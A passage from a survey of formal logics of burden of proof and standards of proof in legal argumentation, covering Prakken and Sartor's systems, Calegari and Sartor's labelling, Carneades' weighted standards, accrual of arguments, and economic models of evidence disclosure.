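3. The plaintiff wants to reply that she was sane. His argument is only as strong as hers, so it does not strictly defeat hers, and he may not use it. He has nothing else and loses.

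Under Dutch and Italian law the plaintiff should win, because the defendant had to prove her insanity and did not. Making the defendant the proponent for the whole game would not help, because she would then also have to disprove the offer and the acceptance whenever the evidence on them was balanced.

### Switching roles issue by issue

Prakken (2001) criticised the two kinds of model then available. The logics did not allow the burden of proof to pass from one party to the other. The models of legal procedure shifted it with every counterargument, although in law only some counterarguments shift it.

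His solution, later named the Litigation Inference System, adds two lists to the input of the game, one of the statements the plaintiff has to prove and one of those the defendant has to prove. The plaintiff still starts as proponent. But a player in the opponent's role who argues for a statement on his or her own list becomes the proponent for it and has to strictly defeat whatever the other side says against it. Otherwise, each reply has the opposite role to the argument it answers.

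If "the defendant was insane" is on the defendant's list, she becomes the proponent at step 2. The plaintiff is now the opponent on this issue, so at step 3 he can reply that she was sane, even though his evidence is no better than hers. She cannot strictly defeat that reply, so he wins. If "the defendant was sane" is on the plaintiff's list instead, he has to strictly defeat her argument at step 3. He cannot, so he loses, as in the first system. He also loses if neither list mentions her sanity.

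The logic now gives the legally correct result, provided someone has drawn up the right lists. In this logic the parties cannot argue about the lists, although in real cases they often do.

### Arguing about the burden

*Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion* (Prakken and Sartor, 2007) replaced the lists with arguments. Its Augmented Litigation Inference System has statements of the form *burden(p, φ)*, meaning that party *p* has the burden of persuasion for φ. The players can support and attack these statements, and rank the arguments for them, like any others. Fixed rules prevent contradictory allocations. For example, if the defendant has to prove that she was insane, she does not also have to prove that she was sane, and the plaintiff has to prove neither.

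Players now choose their own roles. A player who chooses the opponent's role needs only a tie. But the other side can answer a tied argument by arguing that the player who made it has the burden of persuasion, and if that succeeds, the tie no longer helps.

In the insanity case, the plaintiff replies in the opponent's role that the defendant was sane. The defendant repeats her doctor's statement, also in the opponent's role. The plaintiff may not repeat himself here, so he has to argue about the burden of proof. He argues that she must prove her insanity because the law puts the burden of proving an exception on whoever relies on it. If she has no answer, he wins. If she has an equally strong argument that he must prove her sanity, he loses because he cannot strictly defeat it.

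The results for balanced evidence are:

| System | Allocation of the burden for insanity | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Inference System | always on the plaintiff | defendant |
| Litigation Inference System | on the defendant's list | plaintiff |
| Litigation Inference System | on the plaintiff's list, or on neither | defendant |
| Augmented system | the plaintiff shows that the defendant has it | plaintiff |
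| Augmented system | the arguments about the burden are tied | defendant |

The last row reflects a default rule that the plaintiff has the burden of persuasion for his main claim, and for what it depends on, unless he can justify a different allocation. Some default is necessary because disputes about burdens can nest. One party may argue that its rule on burdens outranks the other's, the other may deny a premise of that argument, and then someone has to prove the premise. The augmented system contains finitely many arguments, so one player eventually runs out, and a tie on the last question counts against the plaintiff. In a real dispute the parties can keep adding arguments, and the default determines only who loses when they stop.

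Prakken and Sartor also prove that the augmented system agrees with the earlier one, the Litigation Inference System. If the burdens established by all the arguments that the augmented system justifies are entered as lists in the earlier system, the same arguments are justified there. Arguing about burdens therefore affects the outcome only by determining what is on the lists.

### The same doubt in two Italian courts

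Prakken and Sartor apply the augmented system to an Italian case in which the burden of proof alone appears to have decided the outcome. The police had found a Mr L. with archaeological items, and the state prosecuted him for archaeological theft. Under a 1909 statute, archaeological finds belong to the state, but items found before then could become private property and pass to the owner's heirs. Mr L. said that the items had been unearthed before 1909 and that he had inherited them. At the end of the trial, "absolute uncertainty remained concerning the time of the unearthing", and the judge acquitted him.

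The state then sued Mr L. in the civil courts for the same items. It won at first instance, on appeal and, in February 2006, in the Court of Cassation, the highest court for such cases.

In both proceedings the state could presume that nobody had privately acquired the items before 1909, so Mr L. had to describe circumstances in which they could have become privately owned. The parties disagreed about whether he also had to persuade the court that those circumstances were real. In the model of the criminal trial, the prosecution argues that he did, because he possessed the items. He replies that an accused person cannot have the burden of persuasion for a fact that would prevent a conviction. This principle comes from the constitution and so outranks ordinary law. He could not use that reply in the civil case because no conviction was at stake. The Court of Cassation held that the presumption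 matched what usually happens, and that someone who claims an exceptional case must prove it fully.

Even the Italian criminal courts had disagreed about this. Until shortly before the case, the dominant view was that the possessor had to prove lawful ownership. Under that view, Mr L. would have been convicted on the same evidence. Prakken and Sartor arranged the arguments themselves rather than following the order of the proceedings, so their reconstruction shows that the system can express the two decisions, but not that it would have predicted them.

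### A burden that the statute left open

Their other case is the American *Schaffer v. Weast*, in which the parents of a disabled boy sued their school district for the cost of a private school, arguing that the education programme the district had offered him was not appropriate. The federal statute did not specify who had to prove this. A district court put the burden on the school district, a court of appeals put it on the parents, and in 2005 the Supreme Court agreed with the court of appeals.

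The Supreme Court started from the ordinary rule that whoever seeks relief has to prove the grounds for it. The parents gave two reasons for an exception. One was that the school district knew far more about its programme than they did, and a party should have to prove facts that it is especially well placed to know. The Court answered that the statute already gave parents ways to get the information. In the model, this answer defeats the premise that only the school has this knowledge.

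The parents also argued that schools would put more resources into their programmes if they had to defend them, which would serve the statute's purpose. The Court accepted that this might happen, but said it would also raise administrative and litigation costs, which Congress had repeatedly amended the statute to reduce. Prakken and Sartor represent this as a conflict between two values, appropriate education and lower costs. The amendments support a priority argument that lower costs matter more here.

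The published decisions do not describe the argument about the programme in enough detail to reconstruct it, so the model assumes that each side had some grounds and that neither side's were stronger. If the parents had shown that their grounds were stronger, they would have won even with the burden of proof on them.

### Failing to prove something and proving its opposite

Nobody had found a way to express role switching in Dung's framework, which was a theoretical drawback. In 2011, Prakken and Sartor's *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* replaced it with a change to the defeat relation. Under this change, an argument for something that its author has a special burden to prove defeats its target only if it is stronger, not just equally strong, and the standard of proof determines by how much.

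They call this special burden an *inverted* burden and contrast it with the *default* burden that comes with the main claim. If a party fails to meet a default burden, the statement is left unproved, but if a party fails to meet an inverted burden, the court takes the opposite of the statement as established.

They illustrate this with medical malpractice. A doctor has to compensate a patient if her negligence injured him. Suppose the injury is certain and the evidence on negligence is balanced. If the patient has the burden of proof, as he does by default, the conclusions "negligent", "not negligent" and "must pay" are all defensible, and he loses because he has not proved his claim. Italian law instead makes the doctor prove that she was not negligent. With that inverted burden, the same evidence makes "negligent" justified, and she has to pay.

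According to Prakken and Sartor, courts never invert the burden of persuasion in criminal cases. So if the two sides tie on self-defence, the question stays open, which is enough to acquit the accused.

A court that inverts one burden may have to invert others too. Suppose the doctor says she was not negligent because the operation was risky, and that it was risky because tests showed the patient had bad circulation. The patient produces other tests that show the opposite. Prakken and Sartor think the doctor should have to prove the bad circulation as well, since it is part of her case that she was not negligent, which she has to prove. They give no general rule for how an inverted burden passes from one statement to another and leave this for later work.

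### Calegari and Sartor's two-stage labelling

*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) instead works out as much as possible without the burdens and uses them only for what remains. Its method labels each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. In the first stage, which ignores the burdens, these labels correspond to justified, overruled and defensible.

The second stage leaves the accepted and rejected arguments alone. It relabels an undecided argument for a statement φ according to where the burden of persuasion lies:

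- **Burden on the opposite, −φ.** Accept the argument, unless there is a stronger counterargument that is itself accepted or the argument builds directly on a rejected one.
- **Burden on φ.** Reject the argument if it is no stronger than some counterargument that has not been rejected. Also reject it if anything it builds on directly falls short of being accepted.
- **No burden on either.** Accept the argument only if everything it builds on directly is accepted and every counterargument is either weaker or rejected. Reject it if a stronger counterargument is accepted or if it builds directly on a rejected argument.

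An argument that meets none of these conditions stays undecided.

Their malpractice example uses slightly different rules. A doctor is liable for harm to a patient unless she was not negligent, and a doctor who followed the medical guidelines was not negligent. The burden of proof is on the claim that she was not negligent. The harm is certain, but the evidence on whether she followed the guidelines is balanced.

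| Argument for | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| The patient suffered harm | accepted | accepted |
| She followed the guidelines | undecided | undecided |
| She did not follow them | undecided | undecided |
| She was not negligent | undecided | rejected |
| She was negligent | undecided | accepted |
| She is not liable | undecided | rejected |
| She is liable | undecided | accepted |

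The doctor loses, as she should under Italian law. But the claim that she was negligent is now labelled as accepted, while the claim that she broke the guidelines, the only reason given for calling her negligent, is left undecided. Calegari and Sartor consider this defensible, but they also offer an optional step that extends the labels until they are fully consistent. After that step, the claim that she did not follow the guidelines is accepted too. This turns a rule about who loses when the evidence is balanced into a finding about what the doctor did, even though the evidence for that finding was no better than even.

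### When a burden does not extend to the sub-arguments

An argument usually contains smaller arguments, called *sub-arguments*, for its intermediate steps. Someone who has to prove a conclusion normally has to prove these steps too. For example, if the prosecution's evidence against self-defence comes from a witness who may be unreliable, the prosecution has not met its burden. This is why an argument for a conclusion that carries a burden of proof fails in the second stage if anything it builds on is still in doubt.

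An exception arises when a party has to prove *b* and can do so only by way of *a*, but the law makes the other side prove that *a* is false. Suppose the evidence on *a* is balanced. If the burden on *b* extended to *a*, the party would lose. Calegari and Sartor avoid this by settling *a* before *b*. The burden on "not *a*" makes the argument for "not *a*" fail, so *a* is accepted. The argument for *b* now rests on an accepted step, and if the only case against *b* depended on "not *a*", that case fails too. The party has then proved *b* without convincing evidence for *a*.

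The same happens in the malpractice example if the patient must prove liability and the doctor must prove that she was not negligent. She fails to prove this and has no other argument against liability, so the undisputed harm is enough to meet the patient's burden of proof.

The method has trouble with arguments that refute themselves. Suppose the burden is on "not *c*", and the only argument for *c* starts from "not *c*". Rejecting "not *c*" because of that argument removes the argument's starting point, so no argument against "not *c*" remains. Calegari and Sartor find that the labelling cannot be completed in such a case.

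### Revisions since 2020

Calegari, Riveret and Sartor (2021), in *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation*, merged the two stages. They built the burdens into the defeat relation, as Prakken and Sartor had done in 2011. An argument with a burden on its conclusion defeats an argument for the opposite only if it is stronger, while an argument without a burden needs only to be no weaker. They also changed the labelling so that an argument with a burden on its conclusion is rejected if any argument that defeats it is accepted or undecided.

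This changes what follows when a party fails to meet its burden of proof. In their criminal example, a woman intentionally shot and killed an intruder in her home, but it is unclear whether he was threatening her with a gun or running away. In the 2020 version, the court accepts that she acted in self-defence. In the 2021 version, the burden is on "murder", and the court rejects that argument but leaves the question of self-defence undecided.

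| Method | Self-defence, when the evidence is balanced | Doctor's negligence, when she has to disprove it and the evidence is balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Prakken and Sartor, 2011 | defensible | justified |
| Calegari and Sartor, 2020 | accepted | accepted |
| Calegari and colleagues, 2021 | undecided | undecided |

All three methods acquit the woman and make the doctor pay. The difference between them matters if another decision-maker later relies on the judgment. The criminal court in Mr L.'s case did not find that the items were his, and the civil courts were free to decide that they belonged to the state. "Undecided" describes that acquittal better than "accepted".

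Later work generalized the approach. *Burdens of persuasion and standards of proof in structured argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2021) added standards of proof to the account. *Burden of Persuasion in Meta-argumentation* (Pisano, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) restated it as meta-argumentation, in which some arguments are about other arguments.

Timotheus Kampik, Dov Gabbay and Sartor applied the idea to *abstract argumentation*, which looks only at which arguments attack which and ignores what they consist of. Several sets of arguments can then each be acceptable but conflict with one another. If one set rests only on arguments with a burden and another only on arguments without one, they choose the second. Their *A comprehensive account of the burden of persuasion in abstract argumentation* (2023) allows any number of levels of burden, where the earlier systems had only two, and works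 with several definitions of an acceptable set.

These revisions refined what happens once the burdens are known, but not all of them kept the ability to argue about the burdens. Calegari and colleagues' 2021 model, for instance, takes the burdens as input. They mention argument about the burdens, which the 2007 system supports, only as a possible extension.

### Do burdens come from the rules or from a decision?

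A model that takes burdens as input does not explain where they come from. On one view, which Sartor set out in 1995, they follow from how the law is written. For example, a law might say "an offer and its acceptance make a contract, unless the person accepting was insane" or "an offer, its acceptance and the sanity of the person accepting make a contract". When all the facts are known, both versions recognise the same contracts. They differ only when sanity is in doubt, because the first lets the decider assume it and the second requires proof. The wording therefore determines the burden, and an ordinary logic for rules with exceptions can derive it without a separate list of burdens.

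This view is attractive because people can work out before they go to court what they will have to prove. It also limits judges, who can move a burden only by interpreting the rule differently and have to defend that interpretation.

Prakken, Reed and Walton's *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof* (2005) provides some support for it. They analysed sample disputes in which the burden might shift because of a rule with exceptions, a standard pattern of argument or a mere presumption. They found that disputes about the burden are often implicitly about the precise form of the rules. For example, two lawyers arguing about who must prove sanity may really disagree about which of the two versions of the contract rule is the law, and agreeing on that may end their argument.

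In their dialogue game, a party whose claim is challenged can challenge the challenge. This opens a separate dialogue about whether the claim or its opposite needs an argument. In Prakken's later game, the judge settles this question with a *burden* move. Prakken and Sartor think these dialogues concern the burden of production, but say this needs further study.

The opposing view is that the burden of persuasion must be allocated separately. Self-defence is the best evidence for this view. The law describes self-defence as an exception to murder, and the accused must produce evidence of it, as that wording suggests. But the prosecution bears the burden of persuasion, so the wording cannot determine both burdens in the same way.

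A defender of the first view could answer that the rule treats self-defence as an exception until the accused produces evidence of it, and then changes to make its absence a condition of murder. Carneades, a system that Gordon, Prakken and Walton published in 2007, handles the case this way. Prakken and Sartor object that the changed rule requires too much of the prosecution, which would need a positive argument that there was no self-defence. In a real trial, the prosecution can also win by discrediting the evidence of self-defence, for example by showing that the only witness was elsewhere.

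*Schaffer v. Weast* is also a problem for the first view because the statute said nothing about the burden of persuasion. The Supreme Court considered who had access to the facts, the purpose of the statute and the cost of litigation. Prakken and Sartor add that legal systems give courts some freedom to depart from the usual allocation in special cases, for instance for reasons of fairness. A logic that derives every burden from the wording of the main rule cannot account for such reasons.

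But a separate allocation need not be arbitrary. The Supreme Court relied on a general rule that whoever seeks relief must prove the grounds for it, and the augmented system derives burdens from rules like that one. The two views are therefore closer than they first appear, but they disagree about whether the burden is part of the rule on contracts or murder, or belongs to a separate set of rules that a court can apply and dispute separately. In 2007 Prakken and Sartor treated the burden of production as part of the rule itself and the burden of persuasion as a matter for separate rules, which fits both self-defence and *Schaffer*.

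Even when a model allocates the burden of proof separately, the wording of the main rule can change the result. In the 2021 model, the doctor loses because the rule makes her liable for harm *unless* she was diligent. Suppose the rule instead made her liable *if* there was harm and she was negligent, and she still had the burden of proving her diligence. The patient would then need the argument that she was negligent, which rests on the claim that she ignored the guidelines. That claim is in doubt and nobody has a special burden on it, so under the 2021 definitions the patient loses. He wins only if the court also makes the doctor prove that she followed the guidelines. An adjudicator who moves a burden therefore has to decide whether it also covers the claims underlying the disputed conclusion.

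## Standards of proof and the weighing of arguments

The burden of persuasion determines who loses if a claim is not proved, but the decider also needs to know when a claim counts as proved. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) describes a model in which every statement in a dispute has its own standard of proof. Carneades takes a dispute as it stands at some moment and calculates which statements the arguments so far have proved. It has no rules about who may speak or when.

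An argument in Carneades has a conclusion, a set of premises and a direction, *pro* or *con*. An argument for a statement is also an argument against its opposite, so "the signature is genuine" and "the signature is false" are two sides of one issue. The conclusion of one argument can be a premise of another, but chains of arguments must not be circular. An argument is *applicable* if all its premises hold, and only applicable arguments count when applying a standard of proof.

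### Premises and critical questions

There are three types of premise:

- An *ordinary premise* holds only if the arguments prove it, even if nobody has questioned it.
- An *assumption* holds until someone questions it. After that it needs proof.
- An *exception* is a circumstance that would make the argument inapplicable. It has no effect unless someone proves it.

The party who makes an argument must produce evidence for its ordinary premises from the start, but for its assumptions only once the other side questions them. The other side must produce evidence for any exceptions. The decider can also accept or reject a statement outright, and that decision determines how the model treats the statement.

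The three types help with a disagreement about *critical questions*, which are the standard ways to challenge a common pattern of argument. For an appeal to expert opinion, Walton lists six, such as whether the expert is reliable and whether other experts agree. According to one theory, asking a critical question suspends the argument until the person who made it answers, while a second theory requires the questioner to offer some evidence first. Gordon and colleagues apply the first theory to some questions and the second to the rest.

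Suppose the judge in the 500-euro case had admitted the lab report, in which a document examiner says that the court document is a forgery. Carneades would divide the work as follows:

| Question about the report | Type of premise | Who must produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the examiner an expert on forged documents? | ordinary | plaintiff, at once |
| Did the examiner say that this one is forged? | ordinary | plaintiff, at once |
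| Is the examiner a credible expert? | assumption | plaintiff, once she asks |
| Is the finding based on evidence? | assumption | plaintiff, once she asks |
| Is the examiner unreliable? | exception | defendant |
| Do other experts disagree? | exception | defendant |

If the defendant asks what the finding is based on and the plaintiff has no answer, his argument fails. If she suggests that the examiner is unreliable, her challenge has no effect until she offers evidence. Gordon and colleagues treat the two challenges differently because, they say, it is easier to find examples of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there are none.

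They treat the choice between assumption and exception as a matter of policy. If too many questions count as assumptions, an opponent can stall a sound argument just by asking them. If too many count as exceptions, a bad argument can survive because only its author has the evidence against it. As a general principle, they put the burden of production on the party with better access to the evidence.

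### The four standards

The 2007 version of Carneades can rank arguments but does not measure their strength. To meet its "best argument" standard, for example, a statement needs an applicable argument in its favor that ranks above every applicable argument against it. Gordon and colleagues did not claim that this or their other standards matched the legal standards.

Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, come closer to the law by using numbers. An *audience*, such as a judge or jury, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. Let P be the weight of the strongest applicable argument for a statement and C the weight of the strongest applicable argument against it, with C = 0 if there is none. The standards are then:

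| Standard | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | there is at least one applicable argument for the statement |
| Preponderance of the evidence | the same, and P > C |
| Clear and convincing evidence | preponderance, and P > α, and P − C > β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | clear and convincing evidence, and C < γ |

Gordon and Walton give no values for the thresholds α, β and γ, which they leave to the rules of the particular proceeding.

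The scintilla standard is the only one that a statement and its opposite can both meet. Gordon and Walton use it for the burden of production. One might object that even a worthless argument would then satisfy that burden, but they answer that the other side can still defeat such an argument by asking critical questions or attacking its premises. This leaves the opponent to screen out worthless arguments, whereas in a common-law trial the judge does so. Prakken and Sartor represent the judge's screening as a counterargument that nobody may answer.

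### The same evidence under different standards

In the 500-euro case, the plaintiff argues that the disputed signature matches three others, and the defendant argues that it does not match a fourth. Suppose the judge gives the plaintiff's argument a weight of 0.7 and the defendant's 0.4, and the thresholds are α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2.

The plaintiff has proved his point by a preponderance of the evidence, since 0.7 is more than 0.4. He has not proved it by clear and convincing evidence, because his argument is strong enough by itself but leads by only 0.3, and the standard requires a lead of more than 0.4. He therefore has not proved it beyond reasonable doubt either.

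If the rules set β at 0.2 instead, a lead of 0.3 is enough for clear and convincing evidence, although neither argument has changed. The claim still isn't proved beyond reasonable doubt, because the defendant's 0.4 is above γ.

So β controls how far ahead one side must be. The other two thresholds concern the strength of each side taken alone, as one can see by setting β back to 0.4 and changing the weights:

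| P | C | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | met | fails: lead too small | fails |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | met | fails: P not above α | fails |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | met | met | fails: C not below γ |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | met | met | met |

These definitions have some odd results. Preponderance has no minimum, so an argument with a weight of 0.1 proves a claim if nobody opposes it. "Beyond reasonable doubt" adds only a limit on the opposing argument to the requirements of "clear and convincing evidence". If α and β stay the same, it therefore gives no extra protection to an accused person who offers no counterargument. Avoiding this would require a higher α for criminal trials.

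### Building the standard into defeat

Prakken and Sartor build the standard of proof into the defeat relation. A stronger argument strictly defeats an argument for the opposite conclusion only if the difference in strength exceeds a threshold, β. If the difference is smaller, the two defeat each other, unless one of them carries an inverted burden. In their examples, β is 0 for preponderance and 0.8 for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

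They apply this to a criminal case in which the prosecution has to prove that the accused did not act in self-defence:

| Weight against self-defence | Weight for self-defence | Self-defence is | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | overruled | conviction |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | defensible | acquittal |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | justified | acquittal |

The accused does not need a lead of 0.8 in the last row, because the burden of persuasion is not on him.

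The thresholds α and γ are harder to fit in. Prakken and Sartor treat a violation of either one as an undercutter, so an argument that has to meet the criminal standard loses if it weighs less than α, however weak its opposition is. If α were 0.9, the prosecution's argument in the middle row would be overruled and self-defence would be justified. The accused goes free either way, but on their own analysis of such cases, the question of self-defence should stay open.

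In Carneades, the middle row causes a more serious problem. Suppose self-defence is an exception and has to be proved beyond reasonable doubt. At 0.3 against 0.7 it is not proved, so it has no effect, and the accused is convicted although there is still reasonable doubt. Carneades therefore has to treat the case differently once the accused has produced some evidence. It can make the absence of self-defence a condition of murder. It can also change the standard, so that self-defence counts as proved unless the argument against it ranks higher.

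Prakken and Sartor's method needs no such change halfway through. They also object that when self-defence counts as "proved" in Carneades, the accused appears to have met a burden of persuasion that the law does not place on him.

The two approaches also differ in how a tie affects the rest of the case. Suppose a witness identifies the accused, the accused offers a train ticket as an alibi, and the evidence on whether the ticket is genuine is balanced. If Carneades applies the preponderance standard to the ticket, the ticket is not proved genuine, so the alibi fails and nothing counts against the identification. In Dung's framework, which Prakken and Sartor use, the doubtful alibi can still cast doubt on the identification, so the accused goes free.

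Gordon and colleagues defend this feature of their model. They consider it reasonable for an argument to fail if it depends on a statement that a party had to prove and didn't. This seems wrong for an alibi, since an accused person only has to raise a doubt. Carneades can avoid the result if the decider gives the ticket a standard that a tie satisfies. But someone then has to choose a standard for every intermediate statement and work out how it affects the main claim.

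### Whether weaker arguments add up

Gordon and Walton's standards compare only the strongest argument on each side, so one witness whose testimony has a weight of 0.6 prevails over three opposing witnesses whose testimony has a weight of 0.5 each. Most people would want to know more about the three witnesses before accepting that result.

Combining several arguments for the same conclusion is called *accrual*. Pollock found it natural to suppose that arguments accrue, but he denied that they do. Bart Verheij argued in 1995 that they do accrue, because arguments that would each lose alone may survive together.

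Gordon and Walton let the audience merge several arguments into one and give the result its own weight. They do not add up the weights, because arguments are seldom independent. Witnesses may have agreed on a story beforehand, for example. If two witnesses agree and the testimony of each weighs 0.5, the merged argument would normally weigh more than 0.5. It would weigh less if the witnesses belong to a group whose members are more likely to confirm each other's statements when those statements are false.

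They took this example from Prakken, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, which proposes three principles for any model of accrual:

- A combination can be weaker than its parts. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but some runners find rain pleasant when it is hot.
- Once a combination applies, its parts no longer count separately.
- A flawed argument does not contribute. If a witness was hallucinating, that testimony adds nothing to anyone else's.

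It follows from the first principle that no general formula can calculate the strength of a combination from the strengths of its parts.

Gordon and Walton say that their model satisfies all three principles, but whether it does depends on how the audience uses it. Suppose the audience gives the merged testimony of the two suspicious witnesses a weight of 0.3 but leaves the two original arguments in place. P is then still 0.5, because the standards look only at the strongest argument. Someone has to remove the originals, but the definitions don't require anyone to do so, or to merge the arguments of the three witnesses who lost to one.

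Prakken's first solution automatically generated every possible combination of arguments and let each combination block the smaller ones within it. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of *n* arguments, so ten arguments produce 1,023.

*Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (Prakken, 2019) has the decider judge which side has the stronger set of arguments. Each set contains only the arguments that have survived attacks on their premises and reasoning.

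He illustrates this with a debate about a Dutch bill that would have imposed minimum sentences on repeat offenders for serious crimes. Supporters said it would reduce crime, answer the public's call for harsher sentences and underline society's norms. Opponents said it would damage relations between judges and the legislature and force judges to impose severe sentences in minor cases. They also denied that the bill would reduce crime and that answering the public's call was good.

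To keep the example simple, Prakken ranks the sets of arguments by size. If both denials succeed, there is one argument for the bill and two against it, so the bill loses. If it remains unclear whether answering the public's call is good, the supporters have either one argument or two, and it is defensible to conclude either that the bill is good or that it is not. In a real debate, the decider would have to rank the sets by judging their content.

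*Carneades as a Framework for Informal Logic* (Selinger and Koszowy, 2016) suggests revising how Carneades applies standards of proof when several separate arguments support one conclusion. *Cumulative Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Informal Logic* (Walton and Gordon, 2017) describes a new version of Carneades in which each pattern of argument has its own formula for calculating weight. An argument can then list many possible reasons and gain weight as more of them turn out to be true.

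Gordon (2018) developed these formulas further, arguing that people often weigh pros and cons in ways that are hard to reduce to attacks between arguments. Gordon claimed that in this version, accepting more statements at the start never removes a conclusion, but Prakken gave a counterexample. Without that property, the model doesn't always single out one set of conclusions that a cautious decider should accept. Prakken also points out that it is unclear how a single argument could naturally combine reasons of different kinds, such as an expert's opinion and a statistic.

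### Where the weights come from

The definitions work the same way whether the audience is a judge, a jury or a language model. They do not specify how the audience should choose the weights, which have to come from outside the logic, like the defeat relation in Dung's framework.

A decider can therefore reach almost any result by adjusting the weights. The judge who gave the plaintiff's signature evidence a weight of 0.7, against 0.4 for the other side, found that it was not clear and convincing. At 0.9 it would have been, and the model gives no way to tell which weight is right.

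The philosopher Larry Laudan made a similar complaint about the law. According to *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, he objected to "beyond reasonable doubt" mainly because it turns support from evidence into subjective confidence and so is not a genuine standard of proof. The same objection seems to apply to a test that compares the decider's own weights with a threshold.

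A defender of the model can answer that it at least divides one large judgement into smaller ones. The judge has to weigh each argument separately, and the rules can fix the thresholds in advance. Anyone can check whether the result follows from the weights and thresholds, and which weight it depends on. This makes a biased or careless judgement easier to find, but the model doesn't provide a correct weight to compare it with.

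Prakken and Sartor treat a weight as no more than shorthand for a comparison, such as "this argument is sufficiently stronger than that one". This avoids false precision but makes the standard harder to enforce. If deciders do not share a scale, a rule that sets β at 0.4 has no definite meaning, and each decides how much stronger is sufficient. Agreed examples from past cases could give them a common scale, but neither model includes any.

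Some researchers try to derive the strength of an argument from something more basic. In *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, Yu, Cai and colleagues draw on a theory from ethics to calculate an argument's strength from the weights of the reasons behind it, though someone still has to weigh those reasons.

The parties in a trial also cannot see the audience's weights during the argument, so a lawyer deciding whether to call another witness has to guess them.

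### Weights and probabilities

Gordon and Walton mention the alternative of defining the standards as probabilities, such as 0.51 for preponderance and 0.81 for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but reject it. They argue that probability theory requires statistics that people in a factual dispute usually lack, and that the arguments in a dispute are rarely independent. Prakken and Sartor add that questions about what the law requires are not questions of probability. Prakken's *Analysing reasoning about evidence with formal models of argumentation* presents logics of argument as a worthwhile alternative to probability because they capture the adversarial side of legal evidence.

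Probabilistic models can handle witnesses who are not independent, as Prakken's work on accrual shows. A *probabilistic network* is a diagram of how uncertain facts depend on one another, with a table of probabilities for each fact. If two witnesses support a claim, the table gives the probability of the claim when both testify to it, when only the first does, when only the second does and when neither does. These four numbers can reflect any degree of collusion. But the table doubles in size with each additional witness, so ten witnesses require 1,024 rows.

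A lack of statistics does not rule out using probabilities either. Many probability theorists treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can have without statistics. An audience that knows too little to state a probability has no obviously better basis for giving an argument a weight.

Weights can show how much evidence the decider has on each side, which a single probability cannot. If the arguments on each side weigh 0.8, the decider has strong evidence both ways, whereas if they weigh 0.1, there is hardly any evidence. The probability of the claim might be one half in both cases, but asking for further investigation makes more sense in the second. Oren, Norman and Preece, in *Subjective Logic and Arguing with Evidence*, combine argumentation with a calculus that keeps uncertainty separate from belief and disbelief. Their framework also covers accrual and the burden of proof.

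Probability theory, in turn, retains uncertainty that Carneades discards. Suppose a contract requires an offer and an acceptance, and each has an independent probability of 0.6. The probability of both is only 0.36. In Carneades, if each is proved by a preponderance of the evidence, both premises hold, and the argument for a contract proceeds as if they were certain. Courts often decide a claim element by element, so the model may describe their practice well. But the plaintiff can then win a claim that is more likely to be false than true. With five such elements, the probability that all are true is about 0.08.

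One can also test probabilities against experience. If a decider gives many claims a probability of 0.9 and only six in ten turn out to be true, the decider is overconfident. A weight of 0.9 cannot be tested this way because it does not imply how often such conclusions are true.

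## Models of parties who choose what to tell the decider

The logics and standards of proof described so far take the arguments as given. But a party with a damaging document will usually withhold it, and a decider who weighs the remaining evidence perfectly can still get the wrong answer. Economists therefore model disclosure as a game in which each party chooses what to show and expects the decider to react.

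*Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) surveys two kinds of work. In game theory, the decider hears the parties and then draws the best conclusion available. In mechanism design, the decider commits to a rule in advance, and researchers look for the rule that works best.

### Why a party might reveal bad news

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models parties who can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a fire destroyed a plaintiff's goods, which were worth 100, 200, 300 or 400 euros with equal probability. The plaintiff knows the value, has receipts, and wants as much compensation as possible. He chooses whether to show the receipts, and then the decider, who wants to award the true value, sets the amount.

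If the decider awarded the average, 250 euros, to everyone who showed nothing, plaintiffs who lost 300 or 400 would show their receipts. Only those who lost 100 or 200 would then stay silent, so the decider would lower the award for silence to 150. Plaintiffs who lost 200 would then show their receipts too, leaving only those who lost 100 silent. Economists call this process *unravelling*. It requires the decider to know what the plaintiff wants and that he has receipts, and to assume the plaintiff's loss was the smallest possible when he doesn't produce them.

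Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between the parties can make up for a less suspicious decider. Suppose the defendant has copies of the receipts and wants to pay as little as possible. Even a decider who takes everything at face value will award the right amount, because the plaintiff gains by showing the receipts if the award would be too low, and the defendant gains by showing them if it would be too high.

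The result depends on the assumption that, for every wrong decision, at least one party would prefer the right one and can prove what it is. A defendant who wants to correct an award that is too high cannot do so without copies of the receipts. Competition also fails if both parties prefer the same wrong decision. For example, two companies arguing over who should pay for a chemical spill both gain if the decider underestimates its size.

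### When silence has an innocent explanation

Unravelling fails if the decider cannot tell whether a silent party has evidence. Suppose half of the plaintiffs lost their receipts in the fire. If plaintiffs who lost 300 or 400 euros show any receipts they have and the rest stay silent, the silent plaintiffs lost about 217 euros on average. A plaintiff who lost 200 is better off hiding his receipts, and one who lost 100 receives more than twice his loss. A plaintiff who lost 400 but has no receipts gets only 217.

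*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin 1994) studies this problem with two opposed parties. Each may have evidence that the correct compensation is above or below certain amounts, and both report at the same time. In the equilibrium it describes, the plaintiff reports only evidence that the compensation should be above a given amount, and the defendant reports only evidence that it should be below one.

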